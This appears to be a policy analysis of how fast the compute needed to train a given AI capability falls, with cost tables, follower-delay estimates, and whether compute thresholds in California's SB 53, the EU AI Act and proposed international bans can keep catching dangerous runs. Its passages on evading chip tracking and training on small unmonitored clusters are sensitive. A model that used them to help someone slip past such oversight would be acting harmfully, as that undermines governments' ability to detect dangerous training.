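Mixture of experts is probably the most important method whose scaling is still in dispute. The network contains many alternative blocks, called experts, and uses only a few for each token. Gundlach and colleagues counted it as a constant 2× gain. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a formula in which the gain over an ordinary network rises with compute, and predicts more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (August 2026) compares this with another study's estimate of 20× at 10^20 FLOP. The two figures are far apart, but the gain grows with compute in both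 studies. If either is right, scale accounts for an even larger share of past progress than Gundlach and colleagues thought.

Other gains shrink as models grow. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into corrections of the weights, and new ones often come with claims of a 1.4× to 2× speedup. Wen, Hall and colleagues carefully tested ten of them in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025). The best beat the standard optimizer by 1.4× on models with 100 million weights, but only by 1.1× at 1.2 billion. A follow-up, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), changed how one of the fastest optimizers controls the size of the weights. The modified version kept a speedup of 20% to 30% at 1.2 billion weights, and its lead grew with longer training. Whether a gain survives at scale can therefore depend on details that a first version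 gets wrong, which is a reason to distrust any permanent division between methods whose gains shrink with scale and methods whose gains don't.

### Better data

GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At Ho's best guess of 10× a year, that would mean a millionfold gain in efficiency, and he doubts that their designs differ enough to explain it. Besides scale, he points to better data as an explanation. Developers used to train on barely sorted web pages. They now filter and rewrite their text, generate more of it with other models, and buy material written by experts from companies such as Surge AI, which had over a billion dollars in revenue by August 2025.

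Patel and Han, writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026, measured the contributions of algorithms and data separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they picked one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public text collection. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The collections run from OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more heavily filtered. Patel and Han trained every combination of recipe and collection with 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, and a smaller selection at five levels from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP to see how performance rose with compute.

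Patel and Han compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice. Comparing loss would have been unfair because the models learned from different text. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest data gave an efficiency gain of 12.0× over the oldest, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7×. Per year, that is 1.51× for data and 1.24× for models.

They describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding a fixed bonus for the recipe and another for the data explains 88% of the variation in scores. But independent gains should multiply to about 44×. Changing both at once gave 1.57× a year, which compounds to only 15× over the six years, barely more than the gain from data alone. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they undid several changes together.

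The choice of tests also strongly affects the results. Models trained on the Pile, a large collection that includes patents, computer code and medical papers, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but they might well have done better than them on programming questions. Patel and Han also think their error bars for the model recipes are too narrow, because they could tune little besides the learning rate.

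Patel and Han's main caveat is about model size. A small model has limited capacity, so it performs worse when much of its training text is junk, while a large model can absorb the junk and still learn what is useful. They therefore expect careful data selection to matter less at the frontier. They also expect many model improvements to matter more there, because much of that work keeps long training runs on thousands of chips from breaking down. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP is too small to show this.

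In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, repeating the text as many times as helped. On a sample of 670 million tokens, the unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute but the best at high compute, ahead of all five filtered versions. Adding documents with their words in random order even improved large enough models.

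Unlike the transformer's gain, the gain from filtering thus shrinks as training runs grow, and eventually becomes a loss. Mohri and colleagues project that training on all 240 trillion tokens in their version of the archive would overtake training on a standard filtered set at around 10^30 FLOP, about 2,000 times the largest pretraining run they cite. This is also a long extrapolation, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. Filtering still seems worthwhile for any run that is feasible today.

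### What the yearly rates were measuring

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that people have badly misread the commonly cited rates of algorithmic progress. He accepts that the transformer was a large step, but thinks all the work on network designs and training methods since 2018 has added perhaps another 10× gain, or about 30% a year. He wrote the essay quickly and says he has no experience of training language models.

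He explains the 8-month halving time the same way the derivation does. If the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10 × N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, a comparison with LSTMs would show an extra 10× gain over those seven years, or 39% a year, even if nobody improved anything in between.

A commenter objected that the 2024 study includes many models from after 2018, at different sizes, so it should have found no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That's correct in principle, but the later models are mostly also larger, so the data can't separate the effect of being newer from the effect of being larger very well. Ho, whose study it was, now thinks that almost all existing estimates were misleading, because they count gains from better data or larger runs as gains from new algorithms.

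Forethought calculates that, with compute growing as it did, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is the first version's 21,400×, a doubling about every 7 months. With compute held at 10^18 FLOP, the gain is only 155×, a doubling about every 13 months, and most of even that comes from the one-time switch to transformers.

Byrnes also doubts Amodei's guess of 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. He suspects that some of the 4× comes from engineering that keeps chips busy. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' rated speed, drops to 40% when it buys more chips because they have to wait for one another, and then returns to 60%. Someone inside might call that a 1.5× gain, although the company has only recovered what it lost. Another commenter collected figures that support Byrnes. Large training runs used 46% of the rated speed in 2022 and between 38% and 55% in 2024, with no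 clear upward trend. But the 16,000× may be unfair to Amodei, who gave 4× as the current rate and thought that progress had been slower before.

Byrnes checks his own account against nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes splits this 600-fold fall into 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from engineering and 8× from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the FLOP needed, together by 40× in seven years, or 1.7× a year. The split is guesswork, but the yearly rate is close to what Patel and Han measured.

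The critique is strongest for pretraining. Another commenter argued that reinforcement learning should count as an efficiency gain, because a small model that has learned to reason can match a much larger one that hasn't. Byrnes puts reinforcement learning in a separate category of changes that are hard to express as efficiency. Benchmark-based rates, such as the 6× from the *Rosetta Stone* paper, include some of those changes, so his figure of 30% a year doesn't refute those rates.

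### Someone with little compute

Controlled comparisons at small scale give much slower rates than the 3× to 10× a year in the main estimates:

| Evidence | Training compute | Fall per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, data and models together | 10^19 FLOP | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Byrnes' split of the nanochat result | About 3 × 10^19 FLOP | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, compute held fixed | 10^18 FLOP | 1.9× | 13 months |
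| Gundlach and colleagues, compute growing | Up to 2 × 10^23 FLOP | 3.5× | 7 months |

If the gains came mainly from algorithms that work equally well at every scale, a small group would get the full benefit, but the benefit would be modest. At Byrnes' figure of 30% a year, halving the compute needed takes about two and a half years.

Such a group has better prospects with data, because the clearest gains come from small runs and anyone can download the public collections behind them. But most of those collections are selected from the same web archive, and there is a limit to how much better selection can improve them. The newer gains come from expert material that companies pay for and keep private, though distillation lets outsiders get some of it indirectly. Gains from data also tend to be specific to a subject, so a group that wants one narrow ability may do better than the average rate.

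For a fixed budget, scale-dependent methods favor the largest companies, as people usually assume. In the example with exponents of 0.10 and 0.15, the new method cuts the removable loss by about a fifth for someone with 10^17 FLOP and by half for someone with 10^21. For a fixed target, they help developers with less compute. Reaching a loss of 1 used to take 10^21 FLOP, and now anyone with 10^19 can do it. If a dangerous ability needs a very large run today, a new scale-dependent method would reduce the compute it needs more than the compute needed for easier abilities. Any further reduction would need another discovery.

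What counts as little compute is also relative. At October 2026 rents, about $2 million buys 10^24 FLOP, a million times the 10^18 at which progress looks slow. The transformer's advantage is already very large at that scale. A small group with that budget starts with all the gains of the past decade, but it can't expect to repeat the gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers.

A group with a few million dollars needs to know how fast compute requirements fall between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP, and nobody has published controlled experiments in that range. Comparisons between finished models suggest they fall quickly. The step from GPT-3 to gpt-oss-20b, each trained with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year, and Alibaba's two Qwen models imply a faster one. Larger training runs can't explain either result. Ho, writing in early 2026, says the best models improved considerably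 over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. The model comparisons include post-training and possibly distillation, which the small experiments leave out. The group can use both, so a rate of several-fold a year is more realistic for it than the 1.6× from experiments at 10^19 FLOP.

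## What a fixed capability will cost as efficiency improves

Take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, the time until it has fallen by a total factor of F is

t = log F / log g

The compute needed for a fixed capability falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, a rate typical of research on pretraining. The same fall takes 2.0 years at 10× a year, Ho's best guess for all training, and 1.1 years at 60× a year, Scher's weighted mean for catching up with existing models.

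The table gives the waiting time for each tenfold fall, the number of H100 chips that could then do the run in 100 days, and the cost of renting them. The rent starts from the October 2026 rate of $2.74 per chip-hour and assumes that computation gets 1.49× cheaper every year.

| Training compute | H100 chips for 100 days | At 3× a year | At 10× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | Now, $190 million | Now, $190 million | Now, $190 million |
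| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 2.1 years, $8 million | 1.0 year, $13 million | 0.6 years, $15 million |
| 10^24 FLOP | 290 | 4.2 years, $360,000 | 2.0 years, $860,000 | 1.1 years, $1.2 million |
| 10^23 FLOP | 29 | 6.3 years, $15,000 | 3.0 years, $57,000 | 1.7 years, $97,000 |

Within each row, the slowest rate has the lowest price because chips have had longer to get cheaper. If the capability turns out to need only 10^25 FLOP today, the later waiting times are all one step shorter (2.1, 1.0 or 0.6 years, depending on the rate).

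The extreme case Barnett mentions, a catastrophically dangerous model that someone can train on one consumer graphics card, is further away. A card with a fifth of an H100's speed performs about 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The compute needed would have to fall 40,000-fold, which takes 9.6 years if efficiency improves 3× a year, 4.6 years at 10× and 2.6 years at 60×.

### Cheaper chips

The 1.49× comes from Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, which divides the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by their total cost, adjusted for inflation. The 90% interval for the yearly rate is 1.36× to 1.66×. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is 1.41× a year, so the trend has sped up only slightly, if at all. Nvidia's GB300 costs 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016 and is about 200 times as fast. That is a 37-fold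 improvement per dollar in roughly nine years, also 1.49× a year.

But performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It grew only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, so a forecast for the next year or two could be much too high or too low. Epoch AI tracks purchase prices, and rents can temporarily move in the opposite direction, as they did during the shortage of early 2026. Someone who can't rent chips, or doesn't want a cloud company to know about the run, has to buy them. At Epoch AI's assumed 2025 price of $26,000 per H100, 290 chips cost $7.5 million excluding servers, about four times the rent for one 100-day run.

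Cheaper chips make the most difference when methods improve slowly. If methods become 3× more efficient each year, the cost of renting chips for the training run falls from $190 million to $1 million in 4.8 years at today's price of computation, or in 3.5 years if that price keeps falling on trend. If methods become 60× more efficient each year, cheaper chips bring the cost down to $1 million only six weeks sooner.

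### What happened to earlier training costs

The dollar cost of training a model to a fixed capability has fallen more slowly in the past than in any column of the table. Even the 3× column implies a fall of 4.5× a year once cheaper chips are included. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing in 2020, according to an estimate that Pilz and colleagues cite, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of 3.2× a year. The cost fell 200-fold over four years for ImageNet classifiers, or 3.8× a year, and 600-fold over seven years for GPT-2, or 2.5× a year.

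These rates are a reason for some caution about the faster columns. On the other hand, all three targets are weak models by today's standards, and easy targets tend to give slow rates. The ImageNet and GPT-3 cases also date from before developers routinely trained on the outputs of stronger models.

### Which rate to use

For a group that has to train from scratch with public methods and data, 3× is the most realistic of the three rates, though the dollar costs suggest that even this may be a little high. The 3× rate also fits a case where a ban prevents followers from learning from stronger models.

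Ho's figure of 10× a year, from Epoch AI's newsletter, is the better general estimate of how quickly the compute needed to train a given capability falls for a competent developer who can use every available technique, including post-training. His 80% interval is 2× to 50× a year, so a hundredfold fall could take from 1.2 to 6.6 years.

A government that wants to know how soon others could match a particular new model needs the catch-up rate. In the MIRI study, Scher forecast a rate of 20× for the following year. If that rate continued, the compute needed would fall a hundredfold in about a year and a half. The 60× figure is more useful as a bad case to plan for than as a forecast, because it depends so heavily on one steep line through six models.

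### Rates that may not last

Each column assumes that the compute needed will keep falling by the same factor every year. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic model of research to ask when that would happen. In its simplest form, the model is

dA/dt = c × A^(1−β) × E

where A is the accumulated efficiency gain, E is the compute spent on experiments and c is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, c × E / A^β. If β is above zero, ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the rate stays constant only if experiment compute keeps growing.

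Suppose β is 1 and efficiency is improving 3× a year. If experiment compute stopped growing today, efficiency would improve 3.2× over the next two years instead of 9×, and a 100× improvement would take 90 years instead of 4.2.

Compute spending has kept growing so far. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. The company's compute spending is growing 4× a year, compared with 3× at OpenAI. These totals don't separate experiments from other uses, but a company whose spending grows this quickly can afford many more experiments each year. A serious shortage of chips or money would probably slow the efficiency trend as well.

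### Gains that don't carry over to smaller runs

The table also applies the same factor at 10^24 FLOP as at 10^26. Gundlach and colleagues argue that much of the measured progress came from ever larger runs. If they are right, the table is too optimistic, because the runs needed for a fixed capability get smaller.

Suppose a new method appears every year that saves 10× in a run of 10^25 FLOP, and that its gain is proportional to the square root of the compute used, as with the exponents of 0.10 and 0.15 in the earlier example. The first method cuts the compute needed for our capability from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP. The second saves only 4.6× because the runs are already smaller, and the third saves 2.8×. After three years, the compute needed has fallen by 130× instead of 1,000×. The decline would stop near 10^23 FLOP, where such a method saves nothing.

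Real progress probably slows less than this, because better data selection helps small runs more than large ones. Still, the bottom row of the table is much less certain than the row for 10^25 FLOP, even if the estimate of today's rate is exactly right.

### Is there a lower limit?

A model can't learn a skill without computation, so there must be some minimum amount it needs, but nobody knows what that minimum is for any interesting capability. The loss formula doesn't include one, because it doesn't limit how far better methods can change its constants.

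There may be a minimum amount of training compute for a capability, because a model needs enough weights to store what it knows and enough text to learn it from. If a capability required at least 10 billion weights and 100 billion tokens, ordinary training would take 6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below every row of the table, so a minimum at that level wouldn't affect the projection. The true minimum could also be lower, because a model can look facts up instead of storing them, use only some of its weights for each token, or start from the weights of an existing model.

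The human brain gives another rough comparison. A common middle estimate of its computing speed is 10^15 FLOP per second, though serious estimates run a hundred times higher and lower. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so a person reaches adult expertise with roughly 10^24 FLOP, or anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26. This leaves out whatever evolution built into the brain beforehand, which could have taken the most compute. The comparison makes it hard to argue that broad, human-like ability must always take 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't establish a lower limit, since a better learner than the brain may be possible.

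A gradual slowdown therefore seems more likely to spoil the projection over the next few years than a hard limit.

### Data and know-how

A falling compute requirement only helps people who have the methods and data that make it possible. OpenAI published the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, such advances now spread mostly through leaks, independent rediscovery and employees who change jobs. If efficiency improves 10× a year, a group whose methods are one year out of date needs ten times the compute shown in the table.

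Running out of text is less of a problem for followers. Pilz and colleagues cite a projection that the largest runs could use up the supply of high-quality text by 2026. But at 20 tokens per weight, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses 18 trillion tokens, while one of 10^23 uses only 0.6 trillion. A follower can easily find that much text, but has more difficulty getting the right text, particularly the expert-written material that leading companies buy and keep private.

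The prices in the table also cover only one successful run. A newcomer will probably have several failed runs first, though small runs are easier to manage than runs on tens of thousands of chips.

### The price of an answer falls faster

Prices for using AI models are much easier to find than training costs. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 47% per quarter since 2023, or 13× a year. The estimate covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. The summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports that the cost fell 16× to 19× a year for mathematics and 7× to 10× for games.

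One example is a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science questions. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could reach that score for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 a question. The cost had fallen 725-fold, a rate of more than 80× a year.

That example is much faster than the average because it starts when the score was new. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a newly reached score falls 75× a year at first and 4.7× a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. This is only a weak analogy for training compute, because a temporary price premium has no equivalent in FLOP. If training compute does follow a similar path, the constant rates in the table are too low in the first year and too high later.

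The 13× refers to the price of an answer, not the cost of training, so using it in the projection would be a mistake. Smaller models, better serving software and thinner profit margins all lower that price without making training cheaper. Nils H. Lehr, a reader who commented on the summary, adds that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in price.

Training costs can even rise while prices fall. Suppose a developer replaces a model with a trillion weights, trained on 17 trillion tokens, with an equally good one half the size. To make up for its smaller size, the new model is trained on 45 trillion tokens. Each token it generates takes half as much compute, but training takes 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^26. The developer may be willing to pay for the extra training because it trains the model once and spreads the expense over billions of answers.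 Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that each answer, by contrast, has its own running cost, which the developer can't spread over other users.

Cheap answers help followers indirectly, by lowering the cost of generating text for distillation and by letting people use a capability without training anything. But a user who only buys answers depends on the seller, who can refuse requests or close the account. Someone who trains a model avoids that dependence, which is why the compute barrier concerns training.

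### Followers gain access and leaders gain performance

The table follows one capability, but the developers who had it first keep improving. Pilz and colleagues use the access effect and the performance effect to work out which capabilities three groups get, and when: large developers at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or small groups. At first they assume that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same methods, and that people can only use models they train themselves.

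Suppose these three have 10^27, 10^25 and 10^23 FLOP, and some new capability would take 10^28 FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency improves 10× a year, the large developer reaches it after one year, the company after three and the small group after five, four years behind the large developer. By then the large developer's 10^27 FLOP is equivalent to 10^32 FLOP with today's methods, so the large developer still has 10,000 times as much effective compute as the small group.

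A follower with 1/R of the leader's compute lags by log R / log g years. The projection uses the same formula, so the table's waiting times are also the follower's delays. With a hundredth of the leader's compute, the follower is 4.2 years behind if efficiency improves 3× a year, 2.0 years at 10× and 1.1 years at 60×. If the follower's budget is fixed in dollars, cheaper chips shorten these delays to 3.1, 1.7 and 1.0 years.

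Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of constant spending. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models grows 5× a year, while a fixed budget buys 1.49× more compute each year, so the gap widens 3.4× a year. With methods improving 10× a year, old capabilities would keep spreading, but a developer with a fixed budget would take about five months longer to match each new year's frontier capabilities than it took to match the previous year's.

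A *performance ceiling* has the opposite effect. Computers have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a leader gains almost nothing from a better method, and everyone else catches up. A dangerous capability might also have a ceiling, for example if a model that can already guide someone through every step of an attack could offer little more help by improving. The leaders would then eventually lose their advantage in that capability.

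### Do the leaders meet dangers first?

Pilz and colleagues infer from this model that the largest developers will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. That seems right for abilities that require a very capable general model, but it could fail in several ways.

Some dangerous abilities may not need much compute. Pilz and colleagues note that specialized biological models could help someone design a weapon. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, took about 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A small laboratory could build the first dangerous biological model.

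GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, so a developer with better methods can also overtake one with more compute. This matters less for a government that watches all the large developers than for one that watches only the largest.

A developer can have a dangerous capability without knowing it, and the warning period starts only when somebody notices. Pilz and colleagues warn that testing may miss some dangers until a model is widely available. The public, including people who want to misuse the model, may then discover the danger at about the same time as its developer.

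### How much time that gives

Pilz and colleagues don't estimate the length of this period. It has been short for well-funded competitors, which had far more compute than a small group does. DeepSeek V3 matched GPT-4o after about seven months, and in its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) describes open Chinese models such as DeepSeek R1 as closing in on American models released only months before.

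The delay formula suggests that a small group training its own model, with a thousandth of the leader's compute and a fixed budget, would reach a given capability 4.6 years after the leader at 3×, 2.6 years at 10× and 1.5 years at 60×. These estimates hold only if the group gets the leaders' methods reasonably soon and nobody gives it the finished model. If a developer publishes the weights, or a thief copies them, the delay drops to almost nothing.

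How useful the time is depends on the danger. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers could use their stronger models for defense, such as by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even near a performance ceiling, these developers could run many more copies of their models. Defense may be much harder in biology, since a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker model designed. A year's warning could be enough to repair a lot of software, but it is very little time to develop and distribute a new drug.

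The leaders also cannot extend the period simply by pausing at a dangerous capability. If everyone else keeps improving their methods and the compute needed falls 10× a year, a follower with a hundredth of the leaders' compute still reaches that capability two years later.

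## Whether training runs stay large enough to detect and regulate

A government can stop a follower from training a dangerous model only if it knows about the training run. A run of 10^26 FLOP is hard to miss, but the hardware for a run of 10^24 FLOP fits in a single room. As runs shrink from the larger size to the smaller, some of the signs that inspectors look for become hard to detect sooner than others, and the runs fall below the thresholds in current law.

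### What gives a large run away

Chips are the most useful sign of a large training run, because a government can follow them from the factory. Few plants make high-end AI chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for memory and for the machines that print the circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centers. A secret data center may be hard to find, and a developer may be able to split one run across several smaller sites.

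Other signs of a large training run are the building, its power supply, the money spent and the people involved. The table compares two 100-day runs on H100 chips.

| | 10^26 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 29,000 | 290 |
| Price of the chips at $26,000 each | $750 million | $7.5 million |
| Rent at October 2026 prices | $190 million | $1.9 million |
| Power | 40 MW | 0.4 MW |
| Share of the world's installed AI computing power | 0.24% | 0.0024% |

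The last row uses Epoch AI's estimate of about 12 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, assuming chips take two quarters to install.

Power use and construction quickly become less useful for detecting training runs as the runs shrink. A 40-megawatt site needs a large grid connection, heavy cooling and a lot of building work. Barnett lists satellite images and analysis of power infrastructure among the ways to check for undeclared facilities, but neither helps much at 0.4 megawatts, roughly the draw of 300 American homes. Spending also becomes less revealing. Whoever has to approve $190 million will probably ask what it's for, but many companies could find $1.9 million in an ordinary budget.

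Chip records should stay useful longer, since complete records would work for any number of chips. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, and Barnett points out that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly. If inspectors lost track of 1% of the world's AI computing power, the missing chips could carry out about four training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or about 400 runs of 10^24 FLOP.

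Hiring could also reveal a secret AI program. Few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit them without anyone noticing. This sign doesn't depend directly on compute, but it becomes less useful as good methods spread, because repeating a known method takes less talent than inventing one.

The locations of the largest companies' data centers are well known, but they reveal little about any single training run. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had 20% to 30% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would have occupied about 1% of their combined chips. The rest could have been serving customers or running experiments. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to distinguish these uses by measuring things like power consumption from outside. Regulators therefore depend on the companies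 to count the operations in their own training runs.

### Laws that count operations

Training compute appeals to lawmakers because a developer can calculate it before the run starts, when nobody can test the model yet. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, which President Biden's executive order on AI used in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislatures adopted the threshold.

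California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's guide, *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), this total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". The most demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers, which the California Department of Technology lists as those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

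New York's RAISE Act also uses a 10^26 threshold, 机器之心 reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In California, a developer that crosses the threshold takes on duties of this kind but may still train the model.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, and can amend the threshold to reflect better algorithms or hardware. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

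A fixed number of FLOP corresponds to a different capability each year. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 3× a year, a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP to train in October 2023 will take about 3 × 10^24 in December 2026. At 10× a year, it will take about 8 × 10^22, less than GPT-3's training used.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what lawmakers want from the threshold. To pick out the most advanced models of the day, they would need to raise it as the largest runs grow. Orrick expected SB 53 to run into this problem as more models cross 10^26 and bring more developers under the law. To catch models at a particular level of danger, lawmakers would need to lower the threshold as reaching that level takes less compute.

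The State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the Department of Technology until January 1, 2027 to make its first recommendations on updating the definitions, with new ones due every year after that.

The 10^26 threshold, which determines who files reports, may also come to determine who must meet mandatory safety standards in California. In September 2026, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents, Governor Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The next steps toward mandatory standards followed in November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The threshold will apply to these standards if the new rules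 keep the existing definition of a frontier model.

### Frontier models below the threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, added that people often overestimate the compute used to train its models. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes post-training, so it is comparable to the total that SB 53 counts.

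According to 机器之心, Kaplan says that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capabilities, so total training compute is a much poorer guide to a model's ability than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in any single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its research. It would still need many chips for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A company could therefore own one of the world's largest collections of AI chips without ever training a model above California's threshold.

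OpenAI's largest training runs haven't grown steadily. Each GPT generation had used about 100 times more training compute than the one before, until GPT-5 reversed the trend. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue it.

SB 53 would still partly apply to such companies. A developer that has trained one model above 10^26 operations is a frontier developer, so it must still follow the company-wide rules. But it must publish a report when it releases a new model only if that model's own compute exceeds the threshold.

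Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which the EU already uses. This tenfold cut offsets one year of progress if the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, or about two years if it falls 3× a year.

backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov, who often writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers *most* of its models, so the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable and probably Opus 5.5, may well have used more than 10^26. Suppose Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the methods discovered since then save a factor of 3. Training an equally good model would still take 10^26, and one as good as Fable 5.2 would take more. For the next, larger model, whose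 pretraining Anthropic has postponed, he guesses about 1.5 × 10^27.

All of these numbers are guesses, based partly on Anthropic's model prices and loss curve. Before the disclosure, Nesov thought the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations, about what 50,000 H100s could do in a training run. He now guesses half that much hardware.

The number of operations also depends on the precision of the arithmetic. Older chips do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and Nesov puts the ratio at 4.4 for Nvidia's Rubin chips. California's definition counts every operation equally, so two runs that use the same chips for the same time can fall on different sides of the threshold if one uses 8-bit numbers and the other uses 16-bit.

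Nesov's objection seems right for now, because Anthropic's statement could be true even if the most dangerous models still take more than 10^26 FLOP to train. But that won't keep the threshold effective for long. If Fable 5 did take 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the requirement falls 3× a year, matching it will take 10^26 after one year and 10^25 after about three. A fixed threshold could still catch each year's largest run while missing new models that are as good as last year's.

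### An agreement to prohibit large runs

Missing a model is more serious under a ban than under a disclosure law. In 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed an international agreement to ban large training runs, and Barnett bases his analysis on it. Its main parts are:

- States prohibit training runs above a set amount of compute.
- They move every cluster of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers and check that nobody uses the chips for prohibited training.
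- They track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored sites.
- They restrict research that would undermine the limit, such as work that increases general capabilities.
- They verify one another's compliance, so that each can be confident its rivals aren't cheating.

Barnett prefers to restrict training but let people keep using existing models, because training takes far more chips than running a finished model. A dangerous model is also very hard to get rid of, since its developer has no reliable way to prove to another state that every copy is gone.

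The agreement works only if dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and any model trained below the limit is harmless. Better methods undermine both conditions. At some point, training a dangerous model takes less compute than the agreement permits, so states have to lower the limit. Later, people can train one on clusters that nobody monitors, and lowering the limit no longer helps.

How soon a capability can be trained on an exempt cluster depends partly on how large a cluster is exempt. A hundred H100s can do about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. If the compute needed falls 3× a year, they could train a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today after 4.0 years. If it falls 10× a year, they could do so after 1.9 years. Reducing the exemption to a single server with eight chips would delay this by only 2.3 years in the slower case and 1.1 in the faster one.

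The agreement itself would probably lengthen these times, because restricting research slows the decline. But the estimates also assume that governments know how much compute the dangerous capability takes. Barnett stresses that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, so governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it. He considers continued algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, whereas a state that refuses inspections can accept them later.

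A comment on backslashN's post applies the same reasoning to Plan A, a proposed pause during which developers must publish their algorithmic advances. Publishing them is meant to be safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than Plan A assumes, covert projects are easier and the pause can't last as long.

### Lower limits and smaller clusters

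A lower threshold is the simplest remedy, but lawmakers would have to keep lowering it. They could write a yearly reduction into the law, but they would have to choose the rate, and Ho's 80% interval for the yearly fall in compute runs from 2× to 50×. After three years, the lower rate would divide the threshold by 8 and the higher one by 125,000.

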